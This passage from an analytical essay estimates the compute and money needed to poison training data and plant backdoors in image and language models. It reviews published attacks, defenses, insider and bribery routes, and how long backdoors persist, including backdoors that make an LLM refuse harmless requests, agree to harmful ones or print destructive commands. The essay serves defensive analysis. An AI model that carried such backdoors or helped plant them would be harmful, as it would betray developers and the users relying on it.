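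Executives could hide larger runs. A research chief could order a full-scale run and describe it as a model that didn't turn out well enough to release. One or two such runs might not raise suspicion. Thirty at Grok 4's price would cost almost three times as much as OpenAI's research compute for 2024, and many engineers would have to work on them.

The bigger problem is that many insiders don't need to beat the defense. Someone who can edit the training code may be able to switch the defense off, add the poison after the filter has run, or revise the poison during training. The price of an adaptive attack is irrelevant to them, but it still matters for an insider with narrower access, such as a contractor who supplies labeled data but can't see the code or use the cluster. This person can place poison more easily than an outsider but still has to pay for rehearsals.

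Insiders also risk more than governments do. If a company traces the poisoning to an employee, it can fire them and have them prosecuted, and they won't work in the industry again. This risk is part of the other costs, $K$, in the deterrence condition, and for an individual it may outweigh any compute bill. It deters insiders only if the company keeps logs they can't alter, so people who study secret loyalties want access controls on the training systems to apply to executives as well.

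### A hundred iterations or a thousand

Researchers who test defenses have a different reason to distrust those that only make attacks take more compute. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise testers to check that doubling an attack's iterations doesn't make it more successful, because few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. They want testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" opponent who spends whatever time the best attack requires. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues more bluntly that if two defenses are equally robust, but an attack takes one second on the first and ten seconds on the second, the second is no more secure.

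Both papers are about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool a trained model. In these attacks, an iteration is one small adjustment to one input. If each iteration takes a hundredth of a second, 1,000 take ten seconds, and the chip time costs about half a cent at $2 an hour. Every attacker on RAND's scale can afford either 100 or 1,000 iterations.

In the poisoning attacks at issue here, an iteration can be a full training run of the victim model. An attacker can then afford 100 iterations but not 1,000 if a run costs between a thousandth and a hundredth of the attacker's budget. For a criminal group with $1 million, that range is $1,000 to $10,000 per run. For a level 5 operation, it is $1 million to $10 million, and above $10 million the operation can't afford even 100 iterations. Many commercial models cost at least $1 million to train, so the rule fails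 for them.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to training, but in a setting where it still holds. The attacker downloads a company's released model and fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards. Each iteration is one step in a short fine-tuning run, and the attacker can let the run continue. A poisoner who has to start over with a new surrogate after each update needs much more compute.

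The rule still applies to people who test defenses. A researcher who claims that a defense is expensive to break has little excuse for stopping at 100 rehearsals on a $10 model. Carlini and colleagues also accept reasonable limits on the attacker, and ask that defenses meant to provide security be designed against a realistic adversary. A limit based on chip prices meets these conditions better than an arbitrary cap on iterations.

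### Cheaper routes

A state that couldn't afford to break the defense on a frontier model would probably try something else. *SoK* (2023), a review of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see, notes that real attackers prefer effective methods that take little effort, counting all the work needed to complete an attack. The number of training runs is only part of that effort.

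The most obvious alternative is to recruit an insider. Experts estimated for RAND how likely each level of attacker is to succeed with various methods against an average technology company with basic security. They put both bribery and extortion at no more than 20% for levels 1 and 2, 60% to 80% for levels 3 and 4, and above 80% for level 5. Planting a job candidate is difficult for criminals, but the experts put it at 40% to 60% for level 4 and above 80% for level 5. They put compromising a supplier of equipment or software at 60% to 80% for level 3 and above 80% for levels 4 and 5.

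These scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and any real progress toward stealing the weights counts as a success. Stealing weights requires only read access, while corrupting a model requires write access, which fewer employees have. Still, an attacker could bribe an engineer with the right permissions to alter the training data or code for far less than $240 billion. In the more recent RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that workshop participants consistently treated human intelligence, which includes bribery and planted staff, as the top threat.

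An attacker may also replace the deployed model with an altered copy. This avoids the training-time defense completely because it happens after training. Simply stealing the model is a weaker substitute because the victim's customers go on using the uncorrupted original, though a stolen copy is enough for someone who wants the model's abilities.

An attacker who only cares about corrupting the model pays the price of the cheapest route that works:

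$$C_{attack} = \min(C_{poison}, \; C_{bribe}, \; C_{swap}, \; \ldots)$$

Suppose that poisoning an undefended model costs $100,000, bribing the right employee costs $5 million and swapping the model costs $20 million, with the risk of getting caught included in each price. If a defense raises the price of poisoning to $3 billion, the attacker switches to bribery and corrupts the model for $5 million. That fiftyfold increase is well worth having, but it is far less than the 30,000-fold increase the defense seems to offer, and a state can easily pay $5 million.

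Now suppose the company vets its staff, requires several people to approve any change to the training data, and checks that the deployed model is the one it trained. Bribing staff and swapping the model then cost $500 million each, so the cheapest way to corrupt the model costs $500 million. Without the poisoning defense, it would still cost only $100,000, because the attacker could poison a few web pages. Each protection is worth much more when the others are in place.

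Closing the other routes is expensive. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities that would run finished models and protect them from theft and tampering. They would need limited connectivity, fixed software, and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting research secrets from capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work, some of which may take government support and years of preparation. RAND claims only that even its highest security level could plausibly stop most top-priority state operations.

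Most companies have not made bribery and tampering very expensive. For them, a defense that is expensive to break does little against a state or a well-organized criminal group, which can bribe someone instead. If it blocks the simple attacks that need no rehearsal, it does more against hobbyists and lone hackers, who rarely manage to bribe anyone but can post poisoned pages for almost nothing. A frontier developer that has already made bribery and tampering very expensive gains more from the defense. Poisoning may be the cheapest route left for a state, and it then matters whether the defense raises the cost of poisoning by millions or by billions.

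## Whether breaking a defense really takes full training runs

When someone quotes a price for breaking a defense, it is the price of the best attack found so far. A cheaper attack may exist that nobody has thought of. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attacks that beat the defense, and $C(A)$ is the compute that attack $A$ needs, then

$$C_{true} = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} C(A) \; \le \; C(A_{known})$$

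The quoted compute figure is therefore an upper bound on what an attacker needs. In the invented example, 2,400 victim-scale runs are enough to break the defense. A developer wants to know that 240 runs are not enough, and evidence about a single attack can't establish that. It would take a proof that covers every possible attack or, failing that, a long record of capable people looking for an attack that needs less compute and not finding one.

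Even the upper bound on the compute needed to break a defense holds only if the known attack works. For EPIC and Friendly Noise, the high compute estimate was for an attack that nobody had carried out. Such an estimate could be too high, because a shortcut might exist, or too low, because even the compute-heavy attack might fail, in which case the defense is better than its inventors claimed.

Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly cut the number of training runs needed to poison a model, but mostly for undefended models. It therefore matters whether each attack faced a defense.

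### Looking two steps ahead

The exact method trains a fresh surrogate for every update of the poison. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), whose attack Lu and colleagues later reran, found that an attacker can skip most of that training. The attack looked only two training steps ahead to see what a change to the poison would do. Earlier work on deep networks had looked 60 to 200 steps ahead, and a complete run in the *MetaPoison* setting would take about 100,000 steps.

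Their attacker keeps 24 surrogate models, each at a different stage of training on clean data. For every update to the poison, the attacker copies each surrogate, trains the copy for two steps on data that includes the poison, and measures how close the copy is to mislabeling the target picture. The average over all 24 copies gives the direction in which to change the poison. Each surrogate then trains for one more epoch, and any that finishes training restarts from new random weights.

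Huang and colleagues count 5,760 passes through a network to craft each poisoned image. Their victim models trained for 200 epochs, or 200 passes per image. If clean images go through the surrogate models as often as poisoned ones do, crafting takes as much compute as about 29 victim training runs, and training the surrogates adds another seven. Fully training every surrogate for every update to the poisons would take 1,440 runs. Crafting 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one GPU.

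They give two reasons why such a short look ahead is enough. The first few steps provide most of the useful signal, while numerical errors grow with each further step. Also, poison made with the exact derivative for one surrogate tends to depend on that surrogate's quirks, which a victim with different random weights won't share, so computing the derivative exactly can make the poison worse.

With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes involved. With 0.5% poisoned, it succeeded in just over 15% of attempts against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network design and training settings from customers. None of the attacked systems used a dedicated poisoning defense. Huang and colleagues varied ordinary training settings, including the learning rate, batch size, and random cropping and flipping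 of the pictures, but this weakened the attack only somewhat.

They expected the compute requirement, far above that of fooling a finished model, to give researchers time to prepare, but that time was short. Later the same year, an overlapping team published *Witches' Brew* (2020), the gradient matching attack that EPIC and Friendly Noise were later built to stop. It trains one surrogate on clean data, freezes it, and makes all 250 updates to the poison against the frozen model. The compute for a training run is therefore no longer multiplied by the number of updates $T$, and the whole attack takes little more compute than one run.

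On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, the team avoided using several surrogate models because of the compute required. They turned instead to a version of the attack that needs less compute. So compute does constrain attackers, or at least academic ones.

### Training on simulated poison

Gradient matching had already beaten data augmentation and differentially private training, which adds random noise to each training step. An attacker can counter that noise by adding similar noise to the surrogate's gradients, which takes almost no extra compute. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) then proposed a defense built from the attack itself. This defense has held up better, and it is the best evidence that a real compute barrier might exist.

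The developer splits each small batch of training pictures at random, with about three quarters going into a poison group and the rest into a target group. The targets $x_t$ get a false label $y_{adv}$. A short version of gradient matching, with 5 updates instead of 250, then alters the poison group $x_p$ so that training on it would push the model toward the false label:

$$x_p^* \approx \arg\min_{x_p} L(x_t, y_{adv}, \theta(x_p))$$

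Here $\theta(x_p)$ stands for the model after training on the altered pictures. The developer now takes a training step on both groups with their correct labels, $y_t$ and $y_p$, which lowers

$$L(x_t, y_t, \theta) + L(x_p^*, y_p, \theta)$$

Over many batches, the model learns to label the targets correctly despite the poison. The developer has an advantage because the simulated attack uses the actual model at its current stage of training, while a real attacker has only a surrogate.

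With the defense, a training run on CIFAR-10 took 4 hours and 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes, so the slowdown factor $d$ is about 16, compared with 1.4 for EPIC. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%.

Geiping and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. They found that the attacker does best by training the surrogate with exactly the same defense and settings, then running gradient matching on it as usual. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of 20 trials against an undefended model, but in none against the defended model, even with the matched surrogate.

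Twenty trials is a small number, since an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time. The attack also trained a defended surrogate only once and then made 240 updates without retraining it, so it used roughly the compute of one defended run. The result is good evidence that an attacker limited to one practice training run fails, but very little evidence about an attacker who can do a thousand.

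*MetaPoison*'s success rate also fell under the defense, from 69.5% to 10%. But for that test, Geiping and colleagues downloaded poison that Huang's team had crafted without the defense in mind. An attack that crafts its poison using models at many stages of training has therefore not been adapted to this defense and tested against it.

### Robustness or a hidden gradient

An attack may have a success rate of zero because no poison within the permitted pixel changes can fool the defended model, or because such poison exists but the attack can't find it. The second case is called *gradient masking*, where the gradient the attack follows is flat or points the wrong way. A model with a masked gradient may fail as soon as someone tries a different search method, whereas a really robust model stays safe even when the attacker uses more compute.

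Geiping and colleagues tested an attacker who runs the defense's simulated poisoning inside the crafting loop. This imitates the defense more closely, but it made the attack weaker. They attribute this to gradient masking, because the added randomness made the poison too hard to optimize. Imitating the defense too closely can therefore mask the gradients needed to craft the poison, though their best attack avoids this particular problem.

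Another of their experiments suggests that the robustness is real. They trained a model with the defense, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on poisoned data *without* the defense. The attacker knew the frozen part exactly. Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poisons in the model's internal representation, succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 100% when the model had never had the defense. The defense was not running during the retraining, so it can't have weakened the attack by disrupting the training step, and the model's internal representation must have become harder to poison.

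The defense also weakens gradually as the attacker poisons more data. In the from-scratch tests, Geiping and colleagues raised the poisoned share from 1% to 10%, enough to poison every picture in the poisoned class. The attack's success rose roughly with the logarithm of that share. If the attack's gradient carried no information about the defended model, more poison should have helped much less.

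Some of the protection is probably real. The zero in the from-scratch setting is less certain, because nobody has tried an attack that retrains a defended surrogate as the poison changes. With the 50 updates, 8 surrogates and overhead of 3 from the invented example, and 4.2 hours per defended run, such an attack would take about 5,000 hours on the graphics card that Geiping and colleagues used. Even at $2 an hour, the going rate for far faster chips, it would cost about $10,000. The true overhead may be higher, since the attacker would also have to differentiate through the simulated attacks, but many laboratories could still afford the attack. If its success rate rose steadily with the number of rehearsals, that would be a bad sign for the defense.

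### Paying for the full runs

The *MetaPoison* result suggests that attackers don't need exact derivatives, but the poisoning attack by Engstrom and colleagues suggests that some goals require them. That attack differentiates through the victim's whole training run, and it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 14 percentage points.

The previous best attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the same test. It uses fewer training runs by first picking parameters for a bad model and then looking for poison that would make training settle on those parameters. Its inventors had reported larger drops in accuracy, but they let the poison take pixel values that no real picture can have, which Engstrom and colleagues did not allow.

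The two results may differ because the attackers had different goals. Huang and colleagues wanted one picture mislabeled, which a small push at each stage of training can achieve. Engstrom and colleagues wanted the model to do worse on everything, and the clean 97.5% of the data counteracts that throughout the run. If so, the same defense could take a lot of compute to break when the goal is to degrade the whole model, but little when the goal is a single wrong label.

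The paper plots accuracy after each update but does not state the attack's total compute. The same team used the same method to tune a learning rate schedule in 50 updates. At three runs' worth of compute per update, that many updates would take as much compute as 150 victim-scale runs. The attack could well have needed more, because poisoning 1,000 pictures means adjusting about three million pixel values instead of a handful of settings. However, it used only one surrogate per update, so in that respect it needed less compute than the invented example.

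In this experiment, the victim had no defense and the attacker knew its smoothed training procedure. The researchers smoothed it by replacing one kind of pooling layer, moving the normalization layers and shrinking the network's final output. Without such changes, the derivatives were often infinite.

Ordinary training already hides its gradient from this attack, which could encourage a defender, but the attacker got around this by crafting the poison on a similar model with a more useful gradient. That poison kept most of its effect when used against an ordinarily trained model. An attacker might use the same method against a defense that works by gradient masking.

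The technique has also been used on larger models. Engstrom and colleagues computed the same kind of derivative to choose fine-tuning data for a language model with 2 billion parameters, which raised its test scores by one or two points. They expect that with small proxy models, the calculation could take much less compute.

### No rehearsal at all

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), by contrast, wrote poisoned documents using a simple recipe, without any optimization. They added the documents to the training data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size tested.

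Like the attack that stamps patterns on pictures, this one takes almost no compute, however large the target model. The attacked models had no special defense, a filter might well catch 250 documents that all follow one template, and a simple backdoor is a modest goal. But a developer still has to show that a defense stops such attacks before claiming that breaking it takes thousands of training runs.

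If the same small number of documents works at 600 million and at 13 billion parameters, then attackers who do rehearse can test this kind of backdoor on a small model and get a fair idea of how it will work on a large one.

### A small stand-in for the victim

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) tests how far an attacker can get with a stand-in that takes little compute. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor while someone fine-tunes Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. The trigger, the unwanted behavior and the number of poisoned examples are fixed, so the attacker can only choose which examples to poison. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on that choice.

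An attacker picking 9 examples from a pool of 900 has about $10^{21}$ possible sets, too many to test, since each test means fine-tuning the model and measuring the result. So the attacker tests about 500 random sets and trains a small language model to predict from a set's text how well it will work. This scorer then ranks 500,000 untested sets. The attacker runs the real test on ten of them, eight from the top of the ranking and two at random, and adds the results to the scorer's training data. The attacker repeats the ranking, testing and retraining until the budget runs out.

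Most of these tests use a reduced version of the victim's fine-tuning run, with less clean data, fewer poisons and half as many passes. A reduced run takes about 3 minutes on one data center chip, and a full run takes about 40 minutes. The paper estimates that one small benchmark takes about 76 chip-hours and costs $75 to $150. That compute figure is consistent with 1,500 reduced runs.

The attacker then uses the scorer to pick poison for the full fine-tune, runs about ten full-scale tests, and keeps the best set. This table shows the resulting success rates.

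| Backdoor | Random sets, average | Best set chosen by gradient-based scores | Set chosen with the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 20% | 48% | 80% |
| Prints a destructive command | 29% | 43% | 69% |
| Agrees to harmful requests | 34% | 56% | 58% |

The transfer worked well for two of the backdoors but barely beat the older method on the third. The comparison with random sets slightly favors the chosen sets, because it compares the best of about ten chosen sets with the average of the random ones.

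The attack cost only $150, but it used the compute of many full training runs. Its 76 chip-hours equal 114 full fine-tunes, and the ten full-scale tests bring the total to about 124. The price was low mostly because each fine-tune of the victim model cost about a dollar. If a company spent $100,000 on a fine-tuning run and the ratio stayed the same, the attack would cost about $12 million. In a further test, Muhamed and colleagues attacked a trillion-parameter model through a paid fine-tuning service, using 200 runs on the victim model itself.

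The $150 also covers only repeating the finished method, not developing it. One method the team compared it with builds a poison set by testing every possible addition in turn. On the three small benchmarks, that would take about 9,700 runs of three minutes each, or about 485 chip-hours, and cost more than six times the quoted price. An attacker who copies a published method pays the low price, while one who has to develop an attack on a new defense also pays for failed attempts. That development cost is paid only once and can be spread over many victims.

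The paper also shows how a more efficient attack can lower the upper bound on the compute an attacker needs. On a language model with only 360 million parameters, an attack that used reinforcement learning reached 74% success after about 6,500 fine-tuning runs, while the scorer reached 68% after about 370. Anyone who knew only the first attack would have overestimated the number of runs needed for a comparable result by a factor of almost 18.

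Muhamed and colleagues did not test their poison against active defenses, so this attack hasn't broken one. Their stand-in also had limits when no defense was used. Across nine other language models, the chosen sets beat random selection on six models for two of the backdoors and on four for the third. When they doubled the clean data and kept the poison the same, the attack's success rate fell to 0% under their usual training procedure, but some runs still reached 71% under the more common procedure of training on small random batches.

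### A parallel from released models

Evidence on what happens when attackers persist against an actual defense comes from a neighboring field, the removal of safeguards from released models by fine-tuning. In experiments by Zloczower and colleagues, all 72 defended runs lost resistance as the fine-tuning continued. A test that stopped early would have overestimated the compute needed for the attack.

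The analogy is imperfect because someone who has downloaded a model can see the effect of every step, while a poisoner has to predict a training run that hasn't happened yet. The study is a good reason to distrust short tests, but we can't reliably estimate from it how many victim-scale runs a patient poisoner would need.

### Re-pricing the 2,400 runs

Suppose a better attack than the invented one gets by with 5 updates instead of 50, and each surrogate costs 1% of a victim-scale run. With the other factors unchanged, the count is

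$$5 \times 8 \times 3 \times 2 \times 0.01 = 2.4$$

The attack now takes the compute of 2.4 victim-scale training runs instead of 2,400. For the model that costs $100 million to train, the attack's cost drops from $240 billion to $240 million, which is within the budget RAND attributes to the most capable states. For the small language model that costs $190,000 to train, it drops to $456,000, which even the larger criminal group could barely afford.

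Both assumptions are plausible for undefended victims. *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew* saved more than this, and the reduced runs in *Pick Your Poison* used about 7.5% of the compute of a full run. Nobody has shown that either saving is possible against a defense as strong as Geiping and colleagues'.

The attacker may also want to check the poison at full scale before relying on it, as Muhamed and colleagues did with their ten final tests. One full-scale run with the defense costs $200 million, almost as much as all the crafting, and ten cost $2 billion. An attacker who skips the check saves most of the money but has only results from the stand-in as evidence that the poison works.

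The small stand-in model is a reliable guide only if poisons that work better on it generally also work better on the large victim model, even if the success rates differ. The cross-model results in *Pick Your Poison* suggest that this holds only some of the time, even without a defense.

The defense also has to behave the same way in small and full-scale training, which is doubtful for some defenses. EPIC deletes too much from a very small training set, so poison tuned against it there might not work against EPIC on the full data. With Friendly Noise, a shorter run exposes each picture to fewer noise patterns, so poison that works in that run may fail in a full one. If a defense trains on simulated poison, a large model might learn something from it that a small one lacks the capacity to learn.

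Finally, the attacker has to predict the victim's training setup, including how much clean data the victim will use. Developers rarely publish that figure in advance, and in one of Muhamed and colleagues' tests, doubling it was enough to eliminate the attack's effect.

A laboratory could measure much of this directly by training defended victim models at several sizes, costing say $10 to $10,000 a run, crafting poison only on the smallest, and recording how much of the attack's success remains at each larger size. None of the poisoning studies above did this with a defense in place. If the attack still worked about as well on models that cost a thousand times more to train, it would be hard to maintain that breaking the defense takes thousands of victim-scale runs. If its success fell sharply at the first larger size, an attacker would need surrogates close to the victim's own size, and the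 high cost estimate would be much more believable.

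## Who moves last when the poison must be planted before training

Someone who attacks a finished model can study its defense before choosing an attack. The developer has already released the model, so the attacker can try an input, look at the answer and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which covers attacks on the safeguards of language models, takes its title from this order.

An outsider who poisons training data may have to put the poisoned pages online before the developer has chosen the final mix of data, the order in which the model will read it, or the defense. A *one-shot attacker* must plant the poison before the developer trains the model and can't revise it afterwards. The 2,400 runs in the invented example are rehearsals against a known defense. A one-shot attacker may have to guess which defense the developer will use, and more compute doesn't make the guess right.

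### Photos that must fool every later model

The clearest study of this order of moves, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), is about people who poison data to protect themselves. Fawkes and LowKey are tools that slightly alter a person's photos before they go online. If a company trains a facial recognition model on the altered photos, the model should fail to recognize that person in ordinary ones. The paper uses the field's usual terms, so the "attacker" is the person in the photos and the "defender" is the company that wants to identify people.

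They call the standard way of testing such tools a static game. The attacker alters a set of training pictures, the defender trains once, and the attacker wins if the changes are small and the model mislabels an unaltered picture. Their dynamic game has many rounds. In each round, the attacker posts new pictures and the defender may train on everything collected so far. Both can change their methods between rounds, but the attacker can't change pictures the defender already has.

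Suppose in round 10 the company finds a training method that withstands every alteration used in the first nine rounds. It can train on the old pictures alone and ignore new ones, because faces change little over the years. A better version of Fawkes in round 11 would not protect anyone whose pictures the company already holds.

The experiments used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, a different celebrity played the attacker and altered all of their training pictures. An ordinary model failed to recognize these people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who had not altered their pictures.

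The researchers then let the company adapt. They ran the public tools on pictures of 265 other people and trained the model to treat the altered and unaltered pictures of each person alike. After that, the model recognized people who used the tools as reliably as it recognized everyone else. A separate detector identified altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall.

A company that didn't know about the tools could get much the same result by waiting for newer models. The April 2021 version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model its makers had tuned it against, but it failed against MagFace, a model that had appeared a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace, but it caused an error rate of only 16% on a version of OpenAI's CLIP model that the researchers adapted to faces. People who had started with the first version of Fawkes couldn't restore their protection by switching to the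 newer one. When half of a person's pictures carried the old alteration and half the new one, the error rate on the model that the new version targeted was 6%.

### How a hostile poisoner differs from a photo owner

A hostile poisoner also has to choose the poison before the defender chooses a defense. A developer who stores web pages collected in March can run a filter invented in December over them, and the attacker can't change the stored copies to evade it. Souly and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that publishing their results helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker chooses the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards.

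Other parts of the argument don't apply here. The facial recognition company could train against Fawkes because anyone can download it. A criminal group or a spy agency has no reason to publish its tool, so the developer and the attacker each have to guess the other's method.

The photo owner also has a much harder goal than a poisoner, who may need to corrupt only one widely used model for a few months. The altered pictures must fool every company's model for years, and the protection ends if a single model resists them.

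Photo owners rarely find out whether their alterations worked, since they have no access to the company's model. A poisoner who has tried to plant a backdoor in a public chatbot can test it after release by typing in the trigger. The result comes from a full-scale training run that the developer paid for, and the attacker can use it to prepare poison for the next version. But each release gives the attacker only one such result, and an optimized attack may need dozens or thousands. If the victim uses the model only internally, the attacker may get none.

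### What a one-shot attacker gets from compute

Compute lets a one-shot attacker rehearse. The chance of success in the real run is

$$P = r \times t$$

where $r$ is the attack's success rate in rehearsal and $t$ is the chance that a success in rehearsal carries over to the victim's run. Suppose that the poison works in 80% of rehearsals and that a success carries over a quarter of the time. Then $P = 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$. If the attacker spends ten times as much and gets $r$ up to 1, $P$ rises only to 0.25.

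An attacker can also use compute to raise $t$ by rehearsing against several defenses and several amounts of clean data, though not against filters that nobody has written yet. Each variant requires more surrogates, and poison that has to work against all the variants may work less well against any one.

An attacker who rehearses may not need a separate training run for each test. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a language model) that contained two backdoors along with several unrelated experiments. If an attacker could test ten poisons in one run without interference between them, each test would take a tenth of the compute. This helps an attacker choose among finished poisons more than it helps one improve a single poison step by step.

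Before anything else can carry over, the poison has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would get that far. They worked with stored copies of web pages, so they didn't have to post anything on real sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

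$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. Of the comments inserted, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed a standard set of quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, a number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their attacker can also run the public filters before posting and discard any text that fails, which takes almost no compute. For simple poison, the low inclusion rate mostly means more posting. It is a worse problem for attacks that need every example in a particular small set to get in, such as the nine-example sets of Muhamed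 and colleagues.

The poison must then survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The evidence on this conflicts. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors did not survive it. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, and after clean instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in one with 709 million.

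Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for backdoors that make a model issue a harmful command. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and assumed an outside attacker who doesn't know the training recipe. After three stages of clean training, a backdoor with an ordinary-looking trigger worked on 13% of test prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. With a rare string as the trigger, the backdoor worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so these rates are higher than an attacker would get from a single attempt.

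Both trends are a problem for an attacker who tests poison on small models first. Such tests would have made Hu and colleagues' very effective attack look weak, and Graf and colleagues' attack look better than it was. Neither experiment included a dedicated poisoning defense, and a defense would add another source of error to the attacker's predictions.

### Several chances with the same poison

Poisoned pages may stay online for years and end up in the training data of one model after another. If the chance of success is $P$ in each of $n$ independent training cycles, the chance of at least one success is

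$$1 - (1 - P)^n$$

With $P = 0.2$ and four cycles, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$. The larger criminal group would gain $2 million from a success, so its expected gain rises from $400,000 to $1.18 million without any additional compute.

But the cycles may not be independent. In the example, $P$ was 0.2 because the poison worked in 80% of rehearsals and had a 25% chance of carrying over. Suppose whether the poison carries over depends entirely on whether the developer's filter misses it, and the developer uses the same filter every time. Then there is a 75% chance that the poison fails in all four cycles.

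| What varies from cycle to cycle | Chance of at least one success in four |
|---|---|
| Everything that matters, independently | 59% |
| Only luck in training, with the same filter each time | 25% |
| Nothing | 20% |

A developer who finds the poison once can also delete it from every later training set. Replacing the filter gives the developer another chance to catch the poison, but the new filter might let through poison that the old one caught. Keeping the old filter and adding the new one avoids that risk, though every additional filter also removes some clean data.

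Successful attacks can also be connected, because developers often train a new model on the outputs of an older one, a method called distillation. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tested whether backdoors in image classifiers survive this process. Backdoors with artificial triggers worked almost perfectly in the old model, but almost never in a new model distilled from it on clean data. Another kind of backdoor did carry over, because it relied on features that the model also uses for ordinary pictures. With such a backdoor, one success could affect several generations of models, even if the developer had deleted the original poison.

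The chance per cycle can also change over time. It fell for Fawkes as facial recognition models improved. If Hu and colleagues' trend continues beyond 4 billion parameters, it would rise for some backdoors as developers train larger models. Developers outside facial recognition therefore can't count on newer models alone to defeat old poison.

### How long one poisoning lasts

Some developers fine-tune the existing model on new data instead of training from scratch each time. The model may then never see the old poison again, and the attacker has to hope that the effect lasts. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, measured how quickly it fades.

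The researchers trained a small network on half of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and used the rest for 15 updates. To simulate data that changes over time, they rotated the MNIST digits by another four degrees before each update and shifted the colors of the CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could poison 10% of the data once, either in the initial training or in the first update. The researchers then counted the updates for which the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

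All three backdoor attacks tested faded as clean updates continued. Backdoors planted in the initial training usually lasted longer than those planted in an update, and conspicuous triggers lasted longer than subtle ones. Backdoors faded faster when the data changed faster. Attackers did better if they kept adding poison in later updates, but that is no longer a one-shot attack.

For a simplified class of models, Li and colleagues also derived how much clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. The number of training steps needed is

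$$\frac{\alpha \, \gamma_p}{\epsilon \, (\alpha \sigma_p + (1-\alpha) \sigma_b)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the data and $\epsilon$ is how close the result must come to a model that never saw poison. The other symbols describe the curvature of the training losses on poisoned and clean data. The number grows with $\alpha$, so heavier poisoning should last longer. In the experiments with real networks, this was true only up to a point. Beyond it, more poison made the backdoor fade sooner, and the paper leaves the reason to future work.

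The developer can speed up the forgetting by changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. A constant high rate removed the backdoors but cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60%. A schedule that first raises the rate sharply and then lowers it removed most of them in a single update, and accuracy after 15 updates was still 91%. The attackers had not prepared for that schedule. An attacker who included the updates in the rehearsals might find poison that lasts longer, so the result is weaker evidence about well-funded attackers than about careless ones.

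Language models seem to forget more slowly. Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and near the end. They trained each copy on poisoned data to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Four batches of poisoned data were enough at all three points. An outside attacker therefore doesn't need to know when the model will train on the poison, at least for a backdoor this simple.

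When the researchers continued training on clean data, the backdoor weakened only slowly. At first it also fired on phrases that resembled the trigger, but the clean training soon stopped that. They note that this favors early poisoning, because a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger is harder to find.

### Budgets measured in months

A defense can also use the dates on the data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, describe an attack by two lengths of time instead of the number of poisoned examples. *Earliness* is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and *duration* is the time from the first poisoned example to the last:

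$$\text{earliness} = t_{end} - t_{first} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{last} - t_{first} + 1$$

If an attacker posts poison from March to May and the developer stops collecting in December, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three. Both measures assume the attacker can't backdate anything. That is reasonable if the developer records when each item first appeared, but not if the developer takes the date from the page itself.

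Wang and Feizi use these dates in a defense that trains a separate small classifier on each month of data and lets the latest 24 vote. If an attack began $\tau$ months before the end, it can have changed at most the last $\tau$ classifiers. Ties aside, the vote for label $y$ is safe if, for every rival label $y'$,

$$N_{old}(y) \ge N_{old}(y') + \tau$$

where $N_{old}$ counts only the votes of the older classifiers. Suppose that 20 classifiers choose the right label and 4 choose a rival. An attack that began seven months ago can at worst turn seven right votes into votes for the rival, so the right label still wins by 13 to 11. An eighth month would produce a tie.

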